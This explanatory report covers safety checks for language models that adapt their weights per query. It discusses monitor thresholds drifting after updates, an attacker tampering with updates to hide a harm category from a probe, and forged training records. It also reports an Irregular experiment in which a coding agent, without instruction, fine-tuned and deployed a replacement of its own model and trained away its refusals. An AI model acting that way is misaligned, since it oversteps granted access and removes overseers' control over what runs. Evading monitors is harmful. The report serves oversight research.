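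The second safeguard is to reset the system to a moving average of its adapted settings when the current settings have drifted too far. A reset undoes less of a slow drift, because the average has time to follow it. Suppose a setting moves by 0.01 at every update, and each new value gets a 1% weight in the average. After 1,000 updates, the setting has moved by 10 and the average by about 9, so a reset undoes only about a tenth of the drift. A reset to the original settings would undo all of the drift but also erase everything useful the system had learned about the patient.

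The adapting system classified 67.0% of test windows correctly, but scored only 39.9% when each sleep stage counts equally. Arasu and Jahangiri tested it on one dataset, and they give no figures for their claims that adaptation beat a frozen model and that the gate and reset helped. The gate checks only how certain the model is, so a language model with such a gate could still learn from a harmful document that it predicts with high certainty.

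### When a monitor's threshold no longer fits

Many providers could use a monitor they already have. One common type is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states (the numbers passed between its layers) and gives each prompt a harm score. The provider picks a threshold, often one that flags 1% of harmless prompts. But if the provider tuned the probe on the base model, the threshold may be wrong for the adapted models.

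For example, a monitor might flag every prompt that scores 5 or more. Three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmful ones score 6, 7 and 8. If an update adds 3 to every score, the harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones, but the harmless ones now score 4, 5 and 6, so the monitor flags two of them. If the update subtracts 3 instead, the monitor misses two of the three harmful prompts.

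Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on public models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a probe on one version of a model, then applied it to a later version without changing the probe or its threshold. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

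| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 times | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-following | 6.8 times | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one late training stage to the next | 1.05 times | 82.9% to 83.7% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

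In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data. In the third row, the monitor's detection rate fell by half while its ranking score barely changed. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The ranking score never changed by more than 0.0058, so a provider who checked only that score would have missed these changes.

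The size of the shift depends on the update. Most of the large shifts came from turning a base model into an instruction-following one, a far bigger change than a query-time update. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA for as few as 25 steps. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target when the training data was everyday instructions and 21 times its target when it was safety data. Longer training made the error smaller. Each figure comes from one training run, but they suggest that adding a safety step to every run of the learning rule might restore the model's refusals and also make the monitor raise too many false alarms.

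For a released update, the provider can easily repair the monitor by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new version and resetting the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but detection doesn't always return to its old level. The stored prompts also need protection, because if an attacker can replace ten of them, the repaired monitor may catch fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

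Repeating this for every query would take 1,000 extra prompts per answer, or ten billion a day for the hypothetical service. Setting one threshold in advance on a random sample of adapted variants would take less compute. Antonelli and colleagues did this for their check, using requests that had already gone through the learning rule to set each limit. One threshold would still be too strict for some variants and too loose for others, and nobody has measured how much the right threshold would vary for per-query updates.

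A separate set of harmful prompts, known only to the provider, can help detect tampering with the update itself. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and tried to hide one category of harm from the monitor. They succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without changing the ranking or the overall false-alarm rate. Testing the monitor on held-out harmful prompts revealed all three successful attacks. However, they designed this test after seeing the attack and did not try any attacks meant to evade it.

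### Is an output filter enough?

A provider could screen each variant's replies instead of checking the variant itself. A separate model with fixed weights reads each answer and blocks harmful ones, whichever variant wrote them. This avoids the threshold problem above, because the filter reads text and not the variant's hidden states. It also checks the same text the customer would receive.

Mistaking broken outputs for harmful ones matters less here than in testing, because a customer loses nothing when a filter blocks gibberish. Missing harmful outputs is the greater concern, and Antonelli and colleagues' judge missed six among the 300 answers with human labels.

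An output filter can only catch harm that shows in the text. An invented clause in a contract summary looks like a real one, and an agent's commands can each look harmless but together delete a customer's files. If updates persist, blocking an answer leaves the changed weights in place for the next question, whereas checking the weights lets the provider discard the update.

Using both checks covers more failures and helps the provider decide which alarms a person should review. Suppose the before-and-after check wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, the filter wrongly flags 1%, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 10 million harmless requests a day, both would flag 0.02%, or 2,000. The system could use the base model when either check raises an alarm and send the request to a person only when both do. If the two checks tend to make mistakes on the same requests, reviewers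 would receive more than 2,000 harmless requests a day.

### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay proposes that the provider look inside each variant and check whether the parts that produce refusals are still there and still connected, instead of testing whether the variant still refuses harmful requests.

The essay gives three arguments for checking a model's internal features. First, nobody can test every prompt, but if 50 features produce refusals, a program can check all of them. Second, the check could run after every update, while behavioural tests are too expensive to run that often. Third, a mechanism might weaken before the behaviour changes, which would give the provider an early warning.

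The essay also concedes that the tools don't exist yet. Current methods for finding such features describe a fixed model, and there is no mature way to follow a feature through a series of updates. The first argument also holds only if the list of 50 is complete, and the third only if behaviour depends on the listed features alone. If an update gave the model a new way to comply that bypassed those features, the check would still find them intact.

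A model's hidden states can look almost unchanged overall after an update even though the part that a monitor reads has changed. Shire and Kim compared hidden states before and after each update with a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means identical. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false alarms roughly tripled.

The same problem affects the essay's other suggestion, a drift bound, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. The provider has to choose how to measure that distance. Measuring the change in the weights would have missed the failure of the lopsided network, whose output fell from 1 to 0 after a tiny change. A drop in refusals on a fixed set of questions is a more direct measure, but it requires a behavioural test, with the work that the internal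 check was supposed to avoid.

The early-warning argument can be tested now on small models. Researchers could adapt a model one gradient step at a time and record its refusal rate and the strength of its known refusal features after each step. If the features usually weakened before the refusal rate fell, a provider could stop updating the model when they weakened and answer with the last version from before the weakening.

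## How can an answer be traced back to the weights that produced it?

No check on an adapted model will catch every bad variant. Suppose an assistant adapts its weights to each document, and a nurse reports that it recommended a dangerous dose a week ago. The provider may still have the prompt, but it deleted the adapter seconds after the reply. An investigator gives the same prompt to the base model and gets a sensible answer. The adaptation may have caused the error, or the base model may make the same mistake once in a thousand tries. The investigator can't tell which without the weights that produced the reply.

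A provider can prepare to trace answers by keeping every adapter. It can also log enough information to rebuild an adapter on request by running the learning rule again, which is called replay.

### Keeping adapters or keeping records

Take a model with 32 layers, where each adapter changes two matrices per layer and each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. At rank 8, LoRA stores about 66,000 numbers for each matrix, or about 4.2 million for all 64. At 16 bits each, the adapter takes 8.4 MB. For the hypothetical service with ten million queries a day, the totals are:

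| What the provider keeps | Per answer | Per day | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter | 8.4 MB | 84 TB | 2,500 TB |
| A record for replay | 10 KB | 100 GB | 3 TB |
| Only a hash of the adapter | 32 bytes | 320 MB | 9.6 GB |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But nobody can rebuild a file from its hash.

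The 10 KB figure assumes a short prompt. A forty-page contract is about 120 KB of plain text, and a 128,000-token prompt is about 500 KB. Even if every query were that long, the records would take about 5 TB a day, a sixteenth of the space the adapters need. A learning rule that changed the full matrices would need 256 times as much storage as the rank-8 adapter.

The provider could also keep only the adapters that look suspicious. If a check like the one Antonelli and colleagues built flags 2% of updates, the flagged adapters take up 1.7 TB a day. But complaints will often concern answers from adapters that passed the check, which the provider would have deleted.

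### What a record must hold

A record needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the run:

| Field | What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A hash of the weights in use | Two versions may share a name |
| Adaptation data | The exact text, examples or attempts, in order | A web page or database entry may have changed since |
| Code version | The learning rule's code and the software libraries under it | A library update can change the rounding |
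| Settings | Steps, step size, rank, layers, number format, clipping | The replay trains a different adapter |
| Seed | Seeds for the adapter's starting values, the data order and the reply | The random choices differ |
| Update order | Every earlier update that could affect the answer | The replay starts from the wrong state |
| Hardware | Processor model, number of processors, batch size | Sums round differently |
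| Result | A hash of the adapter, and the reply with the probability of each token | There is nothing to compare the replay with |

Some of these fields come from systems for proving that a training run took place. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an outside verifier starts with a hash of the initial model, a description of the training program and a cryptographic commitment to the dataset. The description includes the LoRA rank, the number format and the policy for random seeds. The hardware and software fields matter because reproducing an answer exactly can depend on them. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the same model and inputs gave bit-identical results when the researchers fixed the processor model, the software versions, the number format and the way they split the model across processors. Results still varied for some models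 that store their weights as low-precision integers.

Some learning rules require a more detailed log. If a rule trains on the model's own attempts, the log should contain the attempts and their scores, because sampling again may produce different ones. If a reply comes from a vote among 32 adapters, the log should contain each adapter's seed and answer. If a model keeps learning while it writes, like TTT-E2E, the log should record where in the reply each update happened.

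When updates persist, their order can follow the history that Zhao and colleagues propose for their Control Map. Replay takes longer, because rebuilding the state after 1,000 updates means rerunning all 1,000. Saving a snapshot every 100 updates reduces that to at most 99.

### Why replay can give different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

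A graphics processor, or GPU, splits long sums among its cores, and the split determines the order in which the numbers are added. The split depends on the batch size, which changes with traffic, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation for varying answers is that cores finish at random times, but according to Thinking Machines Lab this is not the main cause. The operations that a language model uses to write text normally give the same result each time for the same batch of requests.

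The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so that the model always chose its most probable token. The 1,000 replies included 80 different versions. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". If one of those eight had been the harmful reply, an investigator who repeated the request once would almost certainly have got a reply with "Queens, New York" instead.

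Two runs of the same gradient update can differ, even on the same machine with the same batch. In the standard fast method for computing attention, the backward pass, which computes the gradient, lets cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Ordinary answering doesn't have this problem because it doesn't run a backward pass.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further mismatches caused by moving to different hardware. Some processors round once when they compute a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Recording a seed isn't enough to reproduce random numbers, because Nvidia and Apple processors produce different ones from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues solve this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the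 sequence.

Rounding differences start tiny but can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a study in which changing the batch size and the number and generation of processors altered one seven-billion-weight model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Rules that train on the model's own attempts are especially sensitive to these differences, because one changed token can change the rest of an attempt and therefore the data for the next update.

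### What exact replay costs

Engineers have found several ways to make results match bit for bit. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman replies were then identical. That fix covers answering on one type of processor. Across different types, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of Nvidia processor. With the earlier method it improves on, replies matched only most of the time.

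In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) do the training calculations with extra digits and round each intermediate result. Two processors will usually round to the same number, but a value close to the halfway point can be rounded up on one and down on the other. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding, and the auditor copies it in the few cases where the two could disagree. An auditor typically had to correct no more than about 25 values per step.

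Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum in the training of a 1.6-billion-weight language model, so anyone can repeat a single training step on one ordinary computer and check the result against the published hash. *CertiSum* (2026) instead uses four-bit numbers. Their products can often be added in a 32-bit total without rounding, so the order of the sum doesn't matter. With three digits, for example, 100 + 20 + 3 gives 123 in any order. Where the total might not fit, the system switches to slower exact arithmetic.

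| Work | What matched exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Replies on one type of processor, whatever the batch | 42 seconds for 1,000 replies, up from 26 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training two small models on three types of Nvidia processor | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training across Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard software |
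| *CertiSum* | Four-bit training across AMD and Nvidia processors | Often faster than 16-bit training |

The third row compares reproducible training in eight-bit numbers with standard training in 16-bit ones. When both used 16-bit numbers, reproducible training was 12.2 times slower on a single machine. *DASH* (2026) reports that the existing exact mode for attention can cut throughput by up to 37.9%, and presents a new schedule that makes the exact backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

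*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is a solvable engineering problem. That seems right for ordinary training, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek-V4, one of the leading open models, has a fully deterministic training system. Cost is a bigger problem for an adapting service. An auditor can't recover the original rounding afterwards, so the service must use exact arithmetic for every query in case someone complains later.

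Storing the adapters may therefore be cheaper. If a terabyte of storage costs $20 a month, an hour of processor time costs $2, and each adaptation takes five seconds, then keeping one day's adapters for a month costs about $1,700 and running that day's adaptations costs about $28,000. Storage then costs less if exact arithmetic slows adaptation by more than about 6%. For a year's storage, the break-even slowdown is about 73%. A faster learning rule would raise both percentages. The rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues make little sense here, because they took 18 to 20 MB per step for a model with 117 million weights, more than twice the size of the adapter.

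### When a near match is enough

An investigator can often tell whether the adaptation caused a harmful answer without rebuilding identical weights. If the rebuilt adapter recommends the dangerous dose in 8 of 20 tries and the base model never does, the adaptation is clearly responsible, even if the rebuilt weights differ from the originals in the last few digits. If the rebuilt adapter never repeats the error, the result is less clear, because zero failures in 20 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and the record itself may be wrong.

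A good way to compare a rebuilt model with the original is to give it the original reply and compare the probability it assigns to each token with the logged value. This is better than generating new replies, because one near-tie between tokens can make the texts diverge, as it did with Feynman's birthplace. Logging the probabilities for a 500-token reply adds about 1 KB to the record.

The auditor then needs a limit on how far the probabilities may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary by themselves across batch sizes and four types of processor, and reports the spread separately for likely and unlikely tokens. A provider could do the same for its own system:

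1. Replay 299 logged adaptations on the processors and batch sizes that the service uses.
2. Measure the average difference in token probability for each, and set the limit at the largest.
3. Repeat the replays with deliberate errors, such as a different seed, a missing gradient step, a swapped document or no adaptation at all.
4. Count how many of the faulty replays stay under the limit.

The next honest replay has a one in 300 chance of going over the limit, so an auditor who checks 1,000 honest answers should expect about three false alarms. If many faulty replays pass, the limit is too loose to show that the record is accurate, and the provider needs more precise arithmetic.

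Auditors can also compare weights, but they need to measure the error relative to the size of the adapter's change. A common measure instead divides the length of the difference between two sets of weights by the length of the original set. Suppose a weight matrix has length 100 and the adapter makes a change of length 0.1. If the provider skipped the adaptation, the error would be only 0.1% by the common measure, which might fall within the tolerance. Dividing by the length of the adapter's change gives an error of 100%. Even a small error in the weights can matter if the model is as fragile as the lopsided network.

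A near match is least useful for persistent updates, where small differences may grow with each update. An attacker who knows the tolerance can also cheat by making changes that stay within it.

### Checking that a logged update took place

The provider writes the log, so an outsider needs a way to check it. A dishonest provider might skip adaptations to save money, train on undisclosed data, or invent a harmless record after a complaint.

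The provider can send the user signed hashes of the record and the adapter with each reply, so that it can't swap in another record later. If the system learns only from the user's prompt, the user also has a copy of the adaptation data and can confirm that the provider hashed the right text. Users have no such copy when the system trains on documents it retrieved itself.

The hashes don't show that the logged data produced the adapter. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021), a trainer records intermediate weights, the data points used to produce each set, signatures of the data, and details such as the settings, so that a verifier can repeat parts of the run. The paper claims that forging such a record would take at least as much work as the training.

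*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that forging a training record can take much less computation. The attack starts with the target weights and adjusts a data point until training on it appears to produce them. A provider might use the same method to find an innocent-looking record for a harmful adapter. Text would probably be harder to adjust than images, since tokens can't be changed by small amounts, but allowing for rounding errors makes any forgery easier. According to Srivastava and colleagues, later work also forged these records by exploiting the errors that verifiers have to allow for.

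Exact replay removes that room for error. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the whole training run, and both the trainer and the auditor hash the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a history of 1,000 updates, about ten comparisons identify the first disputed update, and a judge only has to rerun that one. The auditor must have the weights, which the owner of a closed model may refuse to share.

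The trainer could also cheat slightly by logging rounding directions that lead to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this allows only small changes, because few values are close enough to the halfway point. They leave a full analysis to future work.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for customers who aren't allowed to see the weights. The provider publishes a hash of the base model and splits the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. During training, it sends the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random, and the provider reruns them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. If the provider has cheated in 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten blocks at random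 will catch it about 65% of the time.

This added 11% to 36% to the training time of two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. It also stored about 64 to 148 MB for each training example, many times the size of a small adapter. These figures are for ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA would reduce part of the storage. A service with millions of adaptations a day could instead apply the check to a random sample of answers. If the service had falsified 1% of its records, fully auditing 300 randomly chosen answers would find at least one false record about 95% of the time.

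Jin and colleagues' method tolerates some rounding error, which works well enough for training. When they used it to check answers, 16-bit numbers produced errors so large that an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct. It reveals nothing else about the inputs, so an auditor can check it without seeing the weights or the data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) produces such proofs for LoRA training. Jin and colleagues consider the approach impractical for large models, and cite a system that took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for one token from a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for every reply, but a provider that kept the necessary data could produce a proof for a single disputed answer.

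An audit has to rebuild the adapter and then confirm that it gives the logged probabilities for the reply. Even a perfect proof of the update doesn't show that the updated model wrote the reply, because the provider could run the logged update and then answer with different weights.

### A model that changed outside the log

These methods all assume that weights change only through the declared learning rule. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI security lab Irregular, describes an experiment in which they changed another way. One open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got every test query wrong.

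The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries and asked it to make sure the application handled them. They didn't mention training or deployment, but the agent had access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. The agent decided that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version in its place. The application and every later copy of the agent then ran on the new weights.

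In a second test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent wrote a program to generate training examples containing the competitors' names, instead of asking the model for answers it would refuse to give. Training on those examples removed the refusal.

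Irregular set up these conditions deliberately. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the tools and weights, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment shows that an agent can do this, but not how often agents do it in real companies.

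If an agent replaced its weights without declaring it, a log of declared adaptations would not record the change. If the system copied the base model's name from a settings file, every later record would name the wrong model, and replays would fail for no apparent reason. A provider can catch the replacement by hashing the weights the server has actually loaded and checking the hash against an approved list. The list and the log should be on a separate system that the agent can't edit. A mismatch would show that the weights had changed, but explaining the change would still require the agent's training data and commands.

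Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model, and evaluating and approving any new model before it goes into service.

### Private data in adapters and logs

The researchers also planted six invented values in the agent's training data, including an API key (a password that programs use), an email address and a home address. TechRadar reports that after the update, the model could reproduce those three without access to the original file. It didn't reproduce the other three, which were arbitrary strings.

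Adapters may therefore contain personal data even after the provider has deleted the prompt. A few gradient steps probably store less than a full fine-tuning run, but methods like TTT-E2E train on the prompt in order to store its contents in the weights. A provider should protect a stored adapter as carefully as the prompt it was trained on and never attach it to another user's request.

Logs for replay are more obviously sensitive, because they contain the adaptation data. The provider can instead store only a hash of the prompt and ask users to supply the document if they complain. It can then check that the document matches the hash and run the replay. But short texts are easy to recover from their hashes. Someone who steals the hash of a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possible numbers until one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this,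 as long as only the provider and the user know the string.

This option fails if the person who complains isn't the one who supplied the document, or if the user wants to hide it, as someone who adapted a model to weapons manuals would. Where deliberate misuse is a serious concern, the provider could keep the full data encrypted, with a separate key for each user. Deleting a user's key makes that user's data unreadable, including in backups.

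How long a provider stores adapters and records should depend on how long harm takes to surface. It could use past complaints to estimate when, say, 95% of complaints about an answer will have arrived, and keep the adapters until then. If that takes 30 days, it could then delete the adapters and keep the much smaller records for a year, which would take about 37 TB at 10 KB each. Complaints about medical or financial advice may come much later than complaints about code, so the provider may need to keep records of that advice longer. The law may also set a minimum storage period.

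Deleting a user's data is much harder when one model learns persistently from all its users, because reconstructing the weights behind one customer's answer means replaying updates from everyone who came before. If the provider deletes one of those people's data at their request, it can no longer replay the updates behind any later answer. Replay could start from a snapshot taken after that person's update, but the snapshot would also preserve whatever the model had learned from them.

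## What do regulators and developers require of systems that keep learning?

Most of the tests, checks and records described so far are voluntary. Medical devices are one field where the law already covers AI that changes after approval, because makers want to improve their software without going back to the regulator each time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device and a plan for changing it at the same time.

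### The FDA's plans for change

FDA has to authorise many medical devices, including diagnostic software, before anyone can sell them. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a plan the agency has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain for devices that use AI. These recommendations aren't binding, and makers can do without a plan and apply for each change separately. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

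1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The modification protocol sets out, for each change, how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against a pass mark fixed in advance, and deliver the update to users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the unmodified device.

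FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the maker retrain the model to work faster if accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as the original, so the maker can release it without applying again. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new application because the plan doesn't cover doses.

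A change covered by the plan will probably still need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol, for example by missing the pass mark. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

The law also prevents a device from drifting through a series of small changes. FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after FDA clears it in a new application. This resembles the earlier suggestion to compare each persistent update with the version evaluators originally approved.

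### A lung-scan program updated under its plan

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report on the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

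Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two results. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed training data:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
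| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 gave three more correct answers among the 83 patients with the disease and three more among the 217 without it, which could easily be chance. But the plan required only evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 points worse on either measure, and both intervals are well above −10.

The strictness of a change control plan depends on the pass marks that the regulator accepts, and that margin is generous. If version 2 had really flagged only 32% of patients with the disease, it would have missed more than a fifth of those whom version 1 catches. With enough test patients, it could still have met both the margin and a separate requirement to flag more than 30%.

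Version 1 also remains in the product. Lung capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, and the system used version 1 alone for them. An adapting system can fall back on its base model in the same way.

Fibresolve doesn't learn while in use. IMVARIA made one planned change, tested it and then froze the weights again, so every doctor with version 2 has the same model.

### Could a plan cover learning in use?

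Under FDA's guidance, a plan could in principle include changes that software makes automatically, which FDA calls continuous learning, as well as those that need a person's approval. The changes may apply to every device at once or only to one hospital or patient. FDA recommends that the plan also state how often updates are expected, which can range from once a year or less to continuously while the device is in use. FDA says only that it "will consider" automatic changes, and it advises makers to limit how far these changes can go and to discuss them with the agency before applying.

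Arasu and Jahangiri's sleep-stage classifier, which adjusts a few settings to each patient's brain signals, would make automatic, local changes of this kind. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the maker could write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Only the normalisation settings change, separately for each patient, and by no more than a stated amount |
| Modification protocol | On recordings from 300 new patients, the adapted classifier agrees with human scorers at least as often as the frozen one, within two points |
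| Impact assessment | A loose electrode could mislead the updates, so the device skips updates on poor signals and can return to its original settings |

The maker can't test each patient's version before use, so it would be testing the learning rule on a sample of patients. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept this, since the agency asks for specific changes that the maker can verify and validate.

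A plan would be much harder to write for a chatbot that adapts to each question than for the sleep classifier, which has five possible answers and a clear measure of accuracy. A chatbot can write anything, and its maker can't list the ways its behaviour might change. The plan would have to limit the learning rule instead, for instance to adapters of rank 8, ten gradient steps and a maximum change in the weights. It could then set pass marks for the average failure rate and the share of bad variants, and require a check on each adapted variant before it answers.

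A maker might also argue that per-query adaptation is part of how the authorised device works and so is not a modification. FDA's wording suggests otherwise, since it treats a device that adapts continuously to new data as continuously modified.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after any substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

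Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to the performance or design of a system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act leaves open how detailed this description must be, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model for it.

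The exception refers to the system's performance as well as to the changes themselves. A provider that documents only its learning rule has described how the weights will change but may have said little about how well the changed models will work. Failure rates measured on a sample of adapted variants would help fill that gap.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might reject applicants from one university and then learn from a staff list that includes none of its graduates. Persistent updates make such feedback loops easy to create. TTT-E2E could create one within a single long answer, because it trains on its own output.

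Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. It doesn't require providers to keep the weights that produced each answer, although the records needed to rebuild an adapter would serve the article's purpose.

None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to medical devices, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). The Commission may also relax some of the Act's requirements for medical devices where existing device law gives equivalent protection,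 and has until 2 August 2027 to decide which.

An update can also trigger a new assessment under EU device law, which has its own rules on changes. Freyer and colleagues report that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a fixed model. A proposal from December 2025 would add change control plans to device law, but the EU's institutions are still negotiating it.

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the proposal but doubt that it will help systems that learn continuously, because a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can predict when applying. They add that American manufacturers' experience shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They want the Commission to specify what evidence and monitoring it expects, and which events outside an agreed plan should trigger a new assessment.

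The same proposal includes regulatory sandboxes, trials in which a manufacturer tests a product under the regulator's supervision. A sandbox could produce the first real evidence on how an adaptive device behaves with patients. But each sandbox covers one project for a limited time, so the regulator would still need a general rule for allowing such devices onto the market.

### Would one adaptation count as a new model?

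Laws on the most capable general-purpose models often apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. Wilf-Townsend argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), published by the legal site Lawfare, that these thresholds become less reliable if models gain abilities through use.

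Both thresholds raise the earlier problem of how to count the compute used in adaptation. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights, five gradient steps on a 1,000-token prompt take about 3 × 10^15 calculations, less than a billionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The hypothetical service with ten million queries a day would use 3 × 10^22 calculations a day and pass that threshold after about 11 months, although no single adapter would come close to it.

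SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It would be hard to call an adapter that exists for a few seconds a new version. Persistent updates are harder to classify, because a year of them could change a model substantially even if no single update did.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, sees a further problem with rules that rely on audits before release. Once each user's copy has learned different things, there are at least as many models as users, and the audit covers only the version they all started from. A copy in a university laboratory could slowly get better at helping to build a biological weapon without anyone intending it.

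Some commentators would regulate AI companies' policies and practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend warns that this approach could also become less effective, because many of the important changes would happen after the company has finished its work. The objection is strongest if people run and train models on their own computers. If the company hosts the model, it still chooses the learning rule, the size of each update and how updates are checked, and a regulator can inspect those choices.

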